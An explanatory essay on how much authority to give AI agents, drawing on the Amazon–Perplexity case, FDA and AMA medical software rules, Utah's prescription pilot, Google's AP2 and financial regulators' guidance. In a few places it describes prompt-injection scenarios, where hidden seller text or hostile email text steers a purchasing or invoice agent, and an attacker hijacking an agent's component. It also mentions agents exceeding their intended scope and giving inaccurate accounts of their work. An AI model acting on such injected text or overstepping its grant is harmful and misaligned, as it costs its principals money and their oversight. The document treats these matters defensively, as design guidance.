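Air Canada's chatbot was on the airline's own website. An agent often acts on a website that belongs to someone else, where its user's permission may not be enough. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been in a dispute over this since November 2025.

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Smith (2026) in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, the Assistant shops by taking screenshots of the user's browser, sending them to Perplexity's servers and receiving instructions on how to navigate Amazon's store. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that it did not allow this. Perplexity chose not to use a label that would have let Amazon see when an agent was active and block it.

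Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case continues. The court had signalled that the question was close, but it found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering accounts with the shopper's permission and without Amazon's. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that an agent might therefore break the law on a site that prohibits agents, even if the account's owner gave it permission.

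On 4 August, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It concluded that the shopper was the one entering Amazon's computers. The court described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and said Perplexity's own servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's. It did not decide whether the shopper's permission outweighed Amazon's refusal.

Perplexity had compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Safari does not navigate a store on its own, and that Perplexity should be responsible for the Assistant's choices because Perplexity's servers directed them. Smith found no earlier case that matched. The court relied partly on the principle that judges should read unclear criminal laws narrowly. It also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make criminals of ordinary shoppers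 who had helped the Assistant gain access.

Under the ruling, the shopper is legally the one who acts, even though software chose most of the clicks. That fits the distinction between authority and accountability, but it doesn't settle how the law will treat agents generally. The court left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, such as harm the Assistant causes, and whether different facts about Perplexity's control would change the result. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

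Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", as Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the August ruling stands.

Amazon has since turned to contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter because the court limited its ruling to the facts before it.

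Amazon had also just blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon's store from it. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says the agent does not identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent cannot see passwords or payment methods.

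For now, a shopper's permission has been enough to defeat the ban under the hacking laws. It may not be enough under her contract with Amazon, because she cannot give an agent rights she does not have. *Delegation Rights* proposes a middle position, in which an account holder would have a limited right to let a machine use her existing privileges, in her name, for as long as she wished. The agent could do only what she could do herself, but the site would no longer have complete discretion to refuse it.

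### The moral crumple zone

Accountability can remain with people and still fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the human operator nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its builders.

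One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the system had sent the command to close it, so the operators believed the valve was shut and made the accident worse. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had to fly by hand, which automation had given them few chances to practise. In both cases the operators made mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them draws attention away from the systems that had made those mistakes likely.

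A clerk who approves 300 invoices in an afternoon is in a similar position. If one payment goes to a thief, the log will show the clerk's name beside the approval. It may not show that an administrator had let the agent edit supplier records, or that the vendor's approval prompt didn't mention the change of account. The company might discipline the clerk without changing the agent's permissions or the prompt.

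Elish's idea does not excuse every operator. If the prompt had shown that the account was new, and the clerk had time to phone the supplier but didn't bother, the clerk would deserve some of the blame. *Behind the Paper* makes the related point that accountability can erode when roles and boundaries blur, even if people are still involved.

The appeals court's ruling could put Perplexity's customers in the same position. It treats the shopper as the one who enters Amazon's computers, but Perplexity decided whether the Assistant would identify itself. If Amazon closed the accounts of people whose agents broke its terms, shoppers could lose theirs over a design choice they did not make and may not know about.

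## How medicine and finance divide advice from action

A clerk is less likely to take the blame unfairly if someone decides beforehand what she must be able to check and which actions need her approval. Medicine and finance both have rules of this kind. In American medicine, the rules often depend mainly on whether a doctor can check the software's advice, while in finance they depend largely on who can place an order or move money.

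### Advice that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, a legal category that includes some software. The 21st Century Cures Act took certain programs that advise health professionals out of that category. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, the agency explains how it interprets the four conditions a program must meet:

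1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as heart monitors.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on it.

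A program that fails any one of these is a device. It can still be sold, but it falls under FDA oversight, and the seller may need the agency's permission first.

Like part of the test for a real recommendation, the fourth condition depends on whether the person can see the basis for the advice and has the time and knowledge to judge it. The FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the information the program uses, and explain in plain language how it works and which data and studies support it. The program should also flag missing or unexpected information in each patient's record. The FDA wants adequate background information even when the software is proprietary, so a developer that kept its method as secret as SCHUFA kept its weights would have trouble meeting the condition.

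Two of the FDA's examples show how much a program's status as a device depends on the supporting material it gives the doctor. In the first, a program searches a database of clinical studies and ranks approved chemotherapy drugs for a patient's type of cancer. It gives the doctor the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study and identifies those that best match the patient. This program is not a device if it also meets the other conditions.

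The second program ranks depression treatments in much the same way. But it doesn't provide the full reports or show which studies best match the patient, so it is a device. Neither program prescribes anything, and the first recommends more dangerous drugs even though it isn't regulated as a device.

When a decision is critical and urgent, the FDA does not accept that a doctor can independently review a program's advice. It cites automation bias, which it says increases when people have too little time to consider other information. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood pressure can therefore stay outside the FDA's focus, but one that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours cannot. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device even though it only alerts somebody.

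The FDA used to discuss urgency under the third condition and now discusses it under the fourth. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, says the overall approach remains the same and the FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as "time critical". A developer whose program asks doctors to see a patient within two days would have to guess whether that decision counts.

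The FDA has relaxed its treatment of programs that give a single answer. It still reads the third condition as excluding them, because one specific answer can direct a doctor's judgement. But when only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements. For example, a program may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

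An agent that ordered the antibiotic itself would be harder to fit into the exemption, because it would replace the doctor's judgement. The exemption therefore excludes software that acts, but also excludes a lot of software that only advises.

Its main weakness is that the fourth condition concerns what the developer intends the doctor to be able to do. In its examples, the FDA expects users to have "sufficient time and training". A hospital that allowed doctors 30 seconds per patient would defeat the purpose of the review without changing the software. Similarly, Cigna's doctors could have opened the files but signed in 1.2 seconds. The EU's highest court avoided this problem in the SCHUFA case by asking how lenders actually used the score.

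### The American Medical Association's three classes

The American Medical Association (AMA) maintains the codes that American doctors use to describe their services, mostly for billing. The AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, which dates from 2021, sorts medical software into assistive, augmentative and autonomous classes so that the codes use those words consistently. The panel responsible for the codes revised the definitions in May 2026. The table's last column adds the doctor's position, which the AMA does not classify in these terms.

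| AMA class | What the software produces | What the doctor does | Doctor's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, with no score, interpretation or conclusion | Interprets the data and writes the report | In the loop |
| Augmentative | A new measure, such as a risk score, but no conclusion | Uses the measure in the patient's care | In the loop |
| Autonomous, Level I | A diagnosis or a recommended treatment | Carries out or rejects the recommendation | In the loop |
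| Autonomous, Level II | A recommendation that will take effect | Has a reasonable opportunity to stop it | On the loop |
| Autonomous, Level III | An action that starts automatically | Reviews the results and can intervene | On the loop |

The AMA classes software as "autonomous" once it interprets a patient's data by itself, which can be well before it acts. A program that diagnoses an eye disease and recommends a referral is autonomous at Level I, even if nothing happens until a doctor agrees. Most people who write about agents would call that program assistive. The line between suggesting and acting falls between Levels I and II of the autonomous class.

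That makes sense for billing codes, which have to describe how much of the medical work a doctor did. A doctor who reads a scan does different work from one who accepts a program's reading of it, though both make the final decision. But a hospital that used the classes to rank risk could get the ranking wrong. An augmentative score that doctors always follow might determine more treatments than a Level I diagnosis that they often reject.

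The revision also changed the middle class, augmentative software. According to the AMA's *Appendix S* (2025), augmentative software required a doctor or other qualified professional to interpret and report its output. The new definition depends more on the output, which must be more than a sum or average of the inputs and must contribute to the patient's care. Under this definition, the software may or may not need a doctor's involvement while it turns inputs into outputs.

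### Who reads a mammogram, and how many people

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening tested software that advised on one decision and largely made another. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to screening supported by AI or to Sweden's standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram.

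*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier safety analysis of the same trial by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure for the AI group. A program called Transpara gave each woman's examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists looked at the images first without the marks, then with them, and decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

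The table combines results from Gommers and colleagues with those from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women included | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
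| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening, or within two years of the last scheduled one. They were the trial's main outcome because a program could detect more cancers just by finding more harmless tumours, without preventing many interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported screening met the researchers' preset standard of being no more than 20% worse, but the trial did not establish that it prevents interval cancers.

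Radiologists still decided which women to call back, and there is good evidence that they did not just approve what the software proposed. The researchers had told them to call back everyone in the riskiest 1% of examinations, except for obvious false alarms. In the safety analysis, which covered about the first 80,000 women, the software put 490 examinations in this group. The radiologists called back only 189 of those women (39%), of whom 136 had cancer.

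The program's score determined how many radiologists read each woman's images. Of the 39,996 women in the AI group at that point, 36,815 (92%) had a score that sent their images to a single radiologist. The researchers wrote the rule, but nobody decided case by case whether a woman needed a second reader. If the program gave a 6 to a woman with a visible tumour, only one radiologist would have a chance to see it, knowing that the program had rated her low-risk.

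Lång and colleagues in Sweden deliberately used people's tendency to follow software, which the FDA treats as a reason for caution. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they saw a low score and to miss fewer cancers when they saw a high one. They found no rise in false alarms but warned that radiologists might come to rely too heavily on the program.

The trial tested the scores, the marks and the allocation of readers together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. According to the safety analysis, all the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. A clinic that bought the program but had newly trained staff read the images alone would be using a different system from the one tested.

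Other researchers have proposed letting software handle low-risk images without a radiologist. The trial did not test this, since a radiologist read every examination, but its results make the idea appealing. Among the 30,464 women with scores from 1 to 7, radiologists found only six cancers, or about one for every 5,000 examinations. Leaving this group to software would mean that no radiologist read the images of about three-quarters of the women in the trial.

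In the United States, a program like Transpara would fail the first of the FDA's conditions because it analyses images, so it would be a device even if it only marked them. The AMA's classes would be harder to apply to its outputs. The marks seem assistive and the risk score augmentative, but neither label covers the score's role in determining how many doctors examine the images.

### Utah's prescription renewals

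An arrangement in Utah with Doctronic, a health technology company, would move a medical decision from a doctor to software in stages. In 2024, the state created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily suspend particular rules so companies can test AI under supervision. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets a 12-month term. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

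The program renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, which include many addictive drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it covers 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control but no injections. Before renewing a prescription, the program must confirm the medicine, ask about side effects and allergies, check for interactions with other drugs and consider whether the treatment still works. It must pass complicated or contradictory cases to a doctor.

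The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases for a program that renews prescriptions. In the first, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the program issues it. In the third, clinicians check only a random sample. The doctor is therefore in the loop in the first phase. From the second phase on, even if the software does not change, the doctor is out of the loop for any prescription that a patient collects before it is reviewed.

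Accounts of the phases differ on how renewals are reviewed. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the program handled that class by itself. Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which the company checks 10% of cases, which is much weaker than reviewing every renewal soon after it goes out.

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated or inferior treatment "for months or years". The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That answer is reasonable for the first phase, but the board's argument applies mostly to the later phases, when physicians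 would do less reviewing.

Doctronic defends the programme by arguing that patients are also harmed when they run out of medicine. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take medicines as prescribed causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription. These are the company's figures. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but also no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, though the office judged that the safeguards greatly limited the risk to ordinary users.

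Results from the first five months give some idea of what the doctors add. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. Counting approval from either physician raises the agreement rate to 97%, but because only those 9% got a second review, that review could only raise the rate. Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data, and the state has since begun an independent review.

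At these rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and a first physician would have held up about 65 of them. In the first phase, those 65 patients wait. In a phase where doctors checked one case in ten afterwards, the doctors would see six or seven of those patients, and the others would already have their medicine. Most would probably be fine, since the second physician usually disagreed with the first one's request, but the sample is too small to show how often a patient would not be.

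The program also erred by being too cautious. Physicians thought it should have approved 31% of the renewals it declined, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would save patients trouble, but the agreement rates from the first five months would then describe an earlier version of the program.

Utah has set a numerical standard for another company, Legion Health. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of Legion's first 250 decisions before the company can move from having them approved in advance to having them reviewed afterward, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would not meet that standard, though the comparison is rough because the two companies may count agreement differently.

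About seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in the first phase, with a physician approving every renewal. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state has meanwhile added three more pilots, for first acne prescriptions, further prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy care plans. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, writes that all three could eventually run without human review. A first prescription gives the software more to decide than a renewal, because no doctor has already chosen the drug.

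### Purchases with and without the buyer present

In Utah, a doctor can hold back a prescription renewal because it must go through a review before it reaches the pharmacy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) builds a similar distinction into online shopping through a shared format that a buyer's agent, a seller and a payment company use to exchange proof of what the buyer authorised.

In the version Google published in September 2025, that proof consists of mandates, digital records that people or companies sign with a cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check which key signed a record and whether somebody has altered it since. The protocol treats a purchase differently depending on whether the buyer is present to approve it.

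Suppose the clerk at the packaging company's customer asks an agent to find a printer that takes four-inch labels. The agent proposes one for $240, with delivery on Thursday. The seller signs the cart, committing to the item and the price. The clerk then reviews the cart and signs it on her own device. The signed cart is called a cart mandate.

If the seller sends a different printer, the cart shows what the seller promised. If the clerk denies ordering anything, the dispute depends on whether she signed or somebody else got hold of her device. The case is harder if the seller delivers exactly what she signed for, but the printer takes only two-inch labels because the agent misread the specifications. Her complaint is then with whoever supplied the agent, and the signed cart is evidence against her unless it also contained the mistake.

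Now suppose she does not want to wait for a good price, so she asks the agent to buy a suitable printer for under $200 before the end of the month and signs those limits in advance. The protocol calls this an intent mandate. It can include the kind of product, an expiry time and the agent's own restatement of the request, so she can notice a misunderstanding before she signs.

Ten days later, at three in the morning, the agent finds a printer for $189 plus $24 for delivery, and buys it. The clerk set the agent's limits, but nobody approved this purchase. If she objects to paying $213, the dispute is over whether her $200 limit included delivery. If the agent had bought a used printer for $150, it would have stayed within every limit she wrote down, and she could only argue that she had obviously meant a new one.

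| | Buyer approves the cart | Buyer signs limits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer signs | The exact item, seller and price | Conditions that a later purchase must meet |
| Who makes the final choice | The buyer | The agent |
| Main question in a dispute | Did the buyer sign this cart? | Does this purchase fit what the buyer signed? |
| Mistake the signature may not catch | The agent misdescribed the item | The limits left something out |

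AP2 gives sellers a way to reduce the second kind of dispute. A seller that cannot tell whether an item matches the buyer's request can ask the buyer to come back and confirm. A separate payment mandate also shows the bank and the card network that an agent took part and whether the buyer was present, so they can treat the transaction as riskier. The protocol provides evidence for a dispute, but the payment network's rules and the law still determine who bears the loss.

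A valid signature also doesn't show whether the agent chose well. A dishonest seller could hide text on its page that leads the agent to choose the seller's $199 printer over a better one for $150, and the purchase would still satisfy the mandate.

### What financial regulators ask of firms

FINRA, the private body that supervises American brokerage firms under the SEC, lists several risks of AI agents in its *2026 FINRA Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025. It warns that agents may act without a person's validation and approval, or go beyond the scope and authority their user intended. It also warns that tasks with many steps can make an agent's results hard to trace or explain.

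FINRA suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to monitor what an agent can access, how to record its actions and decisions, and how to restrict what it does. FINRA does not tell firms to approve every action, and its report creates no new legal duties. FINRA's existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a firm that must supervise its brokers' trades must also supervise trades that an agent places. The most common use of generative AI that FINRA had observed at its member firms was still an assistive one, summarising documents and extracting information from them.

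The Bank of England is more concerned with what agents could do to a whole market. In *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025), its Financial Policy Committee considered highly autonomous trading systems. Such a system might learn that it profits during market stress and then act to make stress more likely, even though nobody intended it to.

Approving trades individually would do little about that, since each order could be legal and profitable. As with the researcher's declined meetings, the problem would appear only in the pattern, or in the combined behaviour of several firms' systems. When the committee described this risk, it lay mostly in the future. In a 2024 survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, firms reported that only 2% of their uses of AI made decisions fully autonomously, but the survey predates most of today's agents.

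### What brings stricter treatment

These rules respond to different features of a system, and each can miss something that another would catch.

| Rule or arrangement | What brings stricter treatment | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FDA conditions | A doctor cannot review the advice, or the software analyses images or signals | A doctor who could review the advice but doesn't |
| Utah's agreement with Doctronic | A new or controlled drug, or a complicated case | Harm that builds up over many routine renewals |
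| AP2 | The buyer is absent when the agent buys | A poor choice within the signed limits |
| The SEC rule that Knight Capital broke | A firm can send orders to the market | Bad advice that leads a person to place an order |

The severity of harm plays a limited part in the FDA's conditions. Cancer drugs can kill, yet a program that ranks them may escape device regulation if an oncologist has time to read the studies. However, the law lets the US health secretary bring a program back under device regulation after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

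Utah gives severity more weight, since it excludes controlled drugs however well the program performs. It also makes the level of review depend on evidence, so a program can be given more authority if its decisions agree with doctors'. Neither the FDA's conditions nor AP2 does this. Under AP2, an agent that has bought 500 printers without a complaint still needs a signed mandate to buy the next one.

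Financial rules can focus on the action because a payment or an order is a distinct event, and software can hold it, limit it or record who authorised it. Medical harm more often happens because a doctor believes something false, so regulators also have to look at the advice. Financial rules also cover some advice, since American brokers owe their customers duties when they recommend an investment, whether or not they place the trade.

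A rule tied to the movement of money would stop the invoice agent at `create_payment` but allow `update_supplier`. A rule modelled on the FDA's fourth condition would require that the clerk be able to see why the account number had changed and have time to phone the supplier. The accounts department would need both rules, because the loss occurs at the payment, but the clerk could still find out why the number had changed when the agent edits the supplier's record.

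## Deciding what authority to give an agent, and taking it back

Both rules apply if the company wants an agent to edit records and pay suppliers. The company could instead let the agent only read and draft, and have the clerk make every change.

### Should the agent act at all?

The economist Daron Acemoglu described this choice in a 2025 essay in The Japan Times. He contrasted "AI as adviser", which gives people tailored recommendations and leaves the decisions to them, with "autonomous AI", in which agents act on their behalf. He asks which kind the technology industry is trying to build, treating the outcome as a choice that companies make.

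Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues make a narrower argument in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They say that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and they object most to agents that can write and run their own code without limits set by a person. In one of their examples, from 1980, American warning computers wrongly reported a Soviet missile attack, and people discovered the error by checking other systems. Their argument allows for agents with less freedom, such as the invoice agent, which has a fixed list of tools. They would still consider it riskier than a copilot.

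The best-known argument for the other side is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), in which the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen responds to the idea that developers should build only AI that gives advice. Branwen expects such systems to lose out for two reasons. First, they are at an economic disadvantage because somebody has to read the advice and act on it, so a trading firm whose software waits for approval will lose to a firm whose software does not. Second, acting makes a system more capable, because an agent can choose what to look at, try things and learn from the results.

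The capability argument is a good reason to let an agent work in many steps, but a weaker reason to give it power over a company's records. A coding agent that only proposes changes already gets the benefits of multi-step work. Bank of Singapore uses agents in a similar way, according to a case study published by IMDA. The agents read clients' tax filings, property documents and company reports, then draft a memo on where each client's wealth came from. Staff check the income and financial documents partway through and approve the final memo, and the agents make no decisions about credit or risk.

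Companies report large savings from agents of both kinds. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore firm, says its system cut the work of answering a security questionnaire from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. The system mainly searches documents and drafts answers, so it did not need power over payments or customer records to save that time. IMDA does not report how long staff spend checking the answers.

Branwen's economic argument depends on how often a company involves a person. Suppose the clerk handles 300 invoices a month, three of which contain new bank details. An invoice takes ten minutes by hand, and an approval prompt takes 30 seconds to read and answer. The agent makes seven calls per invoice, three of which change something.

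| Arrangement | Clerk's time per month |
|---|---|
| The clerk does everything | 50 hours |
| The clerk approves all seven of the agent's calls | 17.5 hours |
| The clerk approves the three calls that change something | 7.5 hours |
| The clerk only phones the three suppliers with new bank details, for ten minutes each | 0.5 hours |

Approving every step wastes a lot of time on harmless ones. If the clerk approves only the changes, the company still saves 85% of the original time. Removing those prompts would save another seven hours a month, worth $280 at $40 an hour, so the prompts pay for themselves if they prevent one $8,400 theft every two and a half years. But people miss many of the bad requests they see, and the phone calls protect against this theft at a much lower cost.

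These invented figures don't account for delay. An invoice can usually wait until the clerk returns from lunch, but a trade often cannot. Branwen's economic argument is therefore strongest where speed matters most, which is also where a person has the least chance of stopping a mistake.

### How to limit a grant of authority

A company should give an agent its own identity before letting it act. If the agent uses an employee's login, the company cannot suspend it without locking out the employee, and cannot tell from the records which of them made a payment. IMDA recommends tying each agent's identity to a user, a department or a supervising agent, and keeping all identities in one central system. Otherwise, a company may lose track of which agents it is running.

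An agent should get only the access its task requires. The Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners give examples of excessive access: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. IMDA adds that employees should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

Both recommend having software enforce the most important limits. If the invoice agent has no `update_supplier` tool and no other access to the supplier records, no wording in an email can make it change one. The drug company MSD takes this approach with agents built into products it buys. By default, each agent can act only within its vendor's product, because the vendor may not have tested what happens when it acts in other systems.

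Permissions can also become outdated while an agent is running. The Five Eyes guidance describes a hypothetical organisation that gives a customer-support agent broad access at startup, then adds another company's scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges. An attacker takes over the component and can use account functions that should need a fresh check each time, because the agent still relies on its earlier permission checks. From there, the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission at every request, and issuing credentials for sensitive actions only when an agent needs them.

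Limits on money and scope can be very specific. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates, the rules for expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent never receives employees' bank details, so hostile text cannot make it reveal them.

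A person should still approve actions that are hard to undo. The Five Eyes agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Dayos follows this advice only partly, since its agent classifies each IT request itself. IMDA also advises refusing an action by default if the approver cannot be reached.

Logs should come from the systems an agent uses, since the agent's own account of its work may be wrong. The agencies recommend that agents be unable to edit those logs. They also suggest starting with little access, adding more as an agent proves reliable, and reducing it after failures. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's case studies, has employees read outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. The company expects to drop this check as the agent improves.

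### A complete grant for the invoice agent

The company could combine these limits in one document. The amounts and periods below are examples, and a larger company might reasonably choose higher ones.

| Part of the grant | Terms |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has its own account, and the head of accounts answers for what it does. |
| Task | It pays invoices for goods that the company has ordered and received. |
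| Reading | It may read the invoice mailbox, purchase orders, delivery records and supplier records. |
| Changes | It may create payments to accounts already on file and send suppliers a standard reply. |
| Prohibited actions | It may not edit supplier records, browse the web, add tools, change its permissions, pass them to another agent or alter logs. |
| Spending | It may pay up to $10,000 per invoice, and up to $10,000 a day in total without approval. It may never pay more than remains on the purchase order. |
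| Approval | A clerk approves every payment above $2,000. If nobody answers, the company does not pay. |
| New bank details | The payment system holds a payment if the invoice and the supplier's record show different accounts, or if anyone changed the record in the past 60 days. A clerk then phones the supplier on a number the company had before the change. |
| Permission checks | The payment system checks these terms for every payment. Each credential works once and expires after ten minutes. |
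| Logs | The email, accounting and payment systems record every call in a place where the agent cannot edit it. |
| Stages | The agent only drafts payments in the first month and needs approval for all of them in the second. After that, the terms above apply. A wrong payment sends it back one stage. |
| Expiry | The grant ends after 90 days unless the head of accounts renews it. A new model or tool sends the agent back to the second stage. |
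| Suspension | Any clerk can suspend the agent, and the staff rehearse doing so every three months. |

When the thief's email arrives, the agent can match the invoice to the order, but it cannot change the supplier's account. It requests a payment of $8,400. The payment system detects two different account numbers, holds the money and prompts a clerk to phone the supplier.

Now suppose hostile text in the email makes the agent omit the new account number from its request. The payment system no longer detects a mismatch, but the payment still needs approval because it is above $2,000. Even if the clerk approves it without looking, the money goes to the account on file, which belongs to the real supplier.

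The daily limit also makes it possible to estimate the worst case. If the agent can spend *C* a day without approval, and the company takes *t* days to notice a problem and stop it, the loss *L* from unapproved payments cannot exceed:

*L* ≤ *C* × *t*

With a daily limit of $10,000, the possible loss is $20,000 if the company needs two days and $50,000 if it needs five. Reading the logs more often therefore reduces the possible loss as effectively as lowering the limit. The formula leaves out payments that a clerk wrongly approves, as well as indirect costs, such as those that result when a supplier refuses to deliver.

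The grant has other gaps. A dishonest supplier could still charge for goods it never sent if someone falsified the delivery record. A thief who tricked a clerk into changing an account 61 days ago would also get past the hold. The company could lengthen the period, but it would then make more phone calls about genuine changes.

### Taking authority back

The agent may keep some of its authority after the company suspends it. The bank may still accept its credential, payments may be waiting in a queue, and a scheduled task may restart it in the morning. Other agents may hold permissions it passed to them. The Five Eyes agencies recommend giving such permissions an expiry date, regularly comparing the register of approved agents with those running, and refusing access to any agent not on the register.

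The company should first cancel the agent's credential at the bank and in the accounting system, then cancel queued payments and scheduled tasks. It should restore damaged records only after that, because an agent that still has access could damage them again. Somebody also has to look for payments made while a supplier's account number was wrong, because restoring the old number doesn't bring back money already sent.

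The company also has to deal with the agent's stored notes, because a replacement that inherits them might treat the thief's account as one the company has already checked. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the country's Digital Transformation Agency advises government bodies to be able to roll systems back, and to securely retire an agent's data, memory, tools and logs along with the agent. A company that suspects theft should keep the logs until it has finished investigating.

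A company may be reluctant to withdraw an agent's authority even when it can. Dayos took 45 days to replace its old IT ticketing system with its agent and says this saves $121,000 a year in licences. If it suspended the agent, it would need another way to handle the roughly 60% of requests that the agent resolves without an engineer. IMDA warns that if staff lose skills, this can affect a company's ability to keep operating. The accounts department could prepare by processing a day's invoices by hand at each rehearsal, which would also show whether staff still know how to do it.

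### Where official guidance disagrees

Singapore announced its governance framework for agentic AI at Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) emphasises that humans remain ultimately accountable. IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations that plan to use agents. Those that follow it weigh the risks against the benefits, limit what the agents can do, and decide whether they can accept the remaining risk.

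The Five Eyes guidance of May 2026 is also voluntary but much more cautious. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest considering other ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value tasks. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency.

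Article 14 of the EU AI Act legally binds only providers and deployers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, whether or not those systems are agents. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them safely. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. But when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The postponement to December 2027 for Annex III systems also covers Article 14.

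| | Singapore's framework | Five Eyes guidance | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding once it applies |
| What it covers | Agents that organisations deploy | Agents, especially in government and critical infrastructure | High-risk AI systems |
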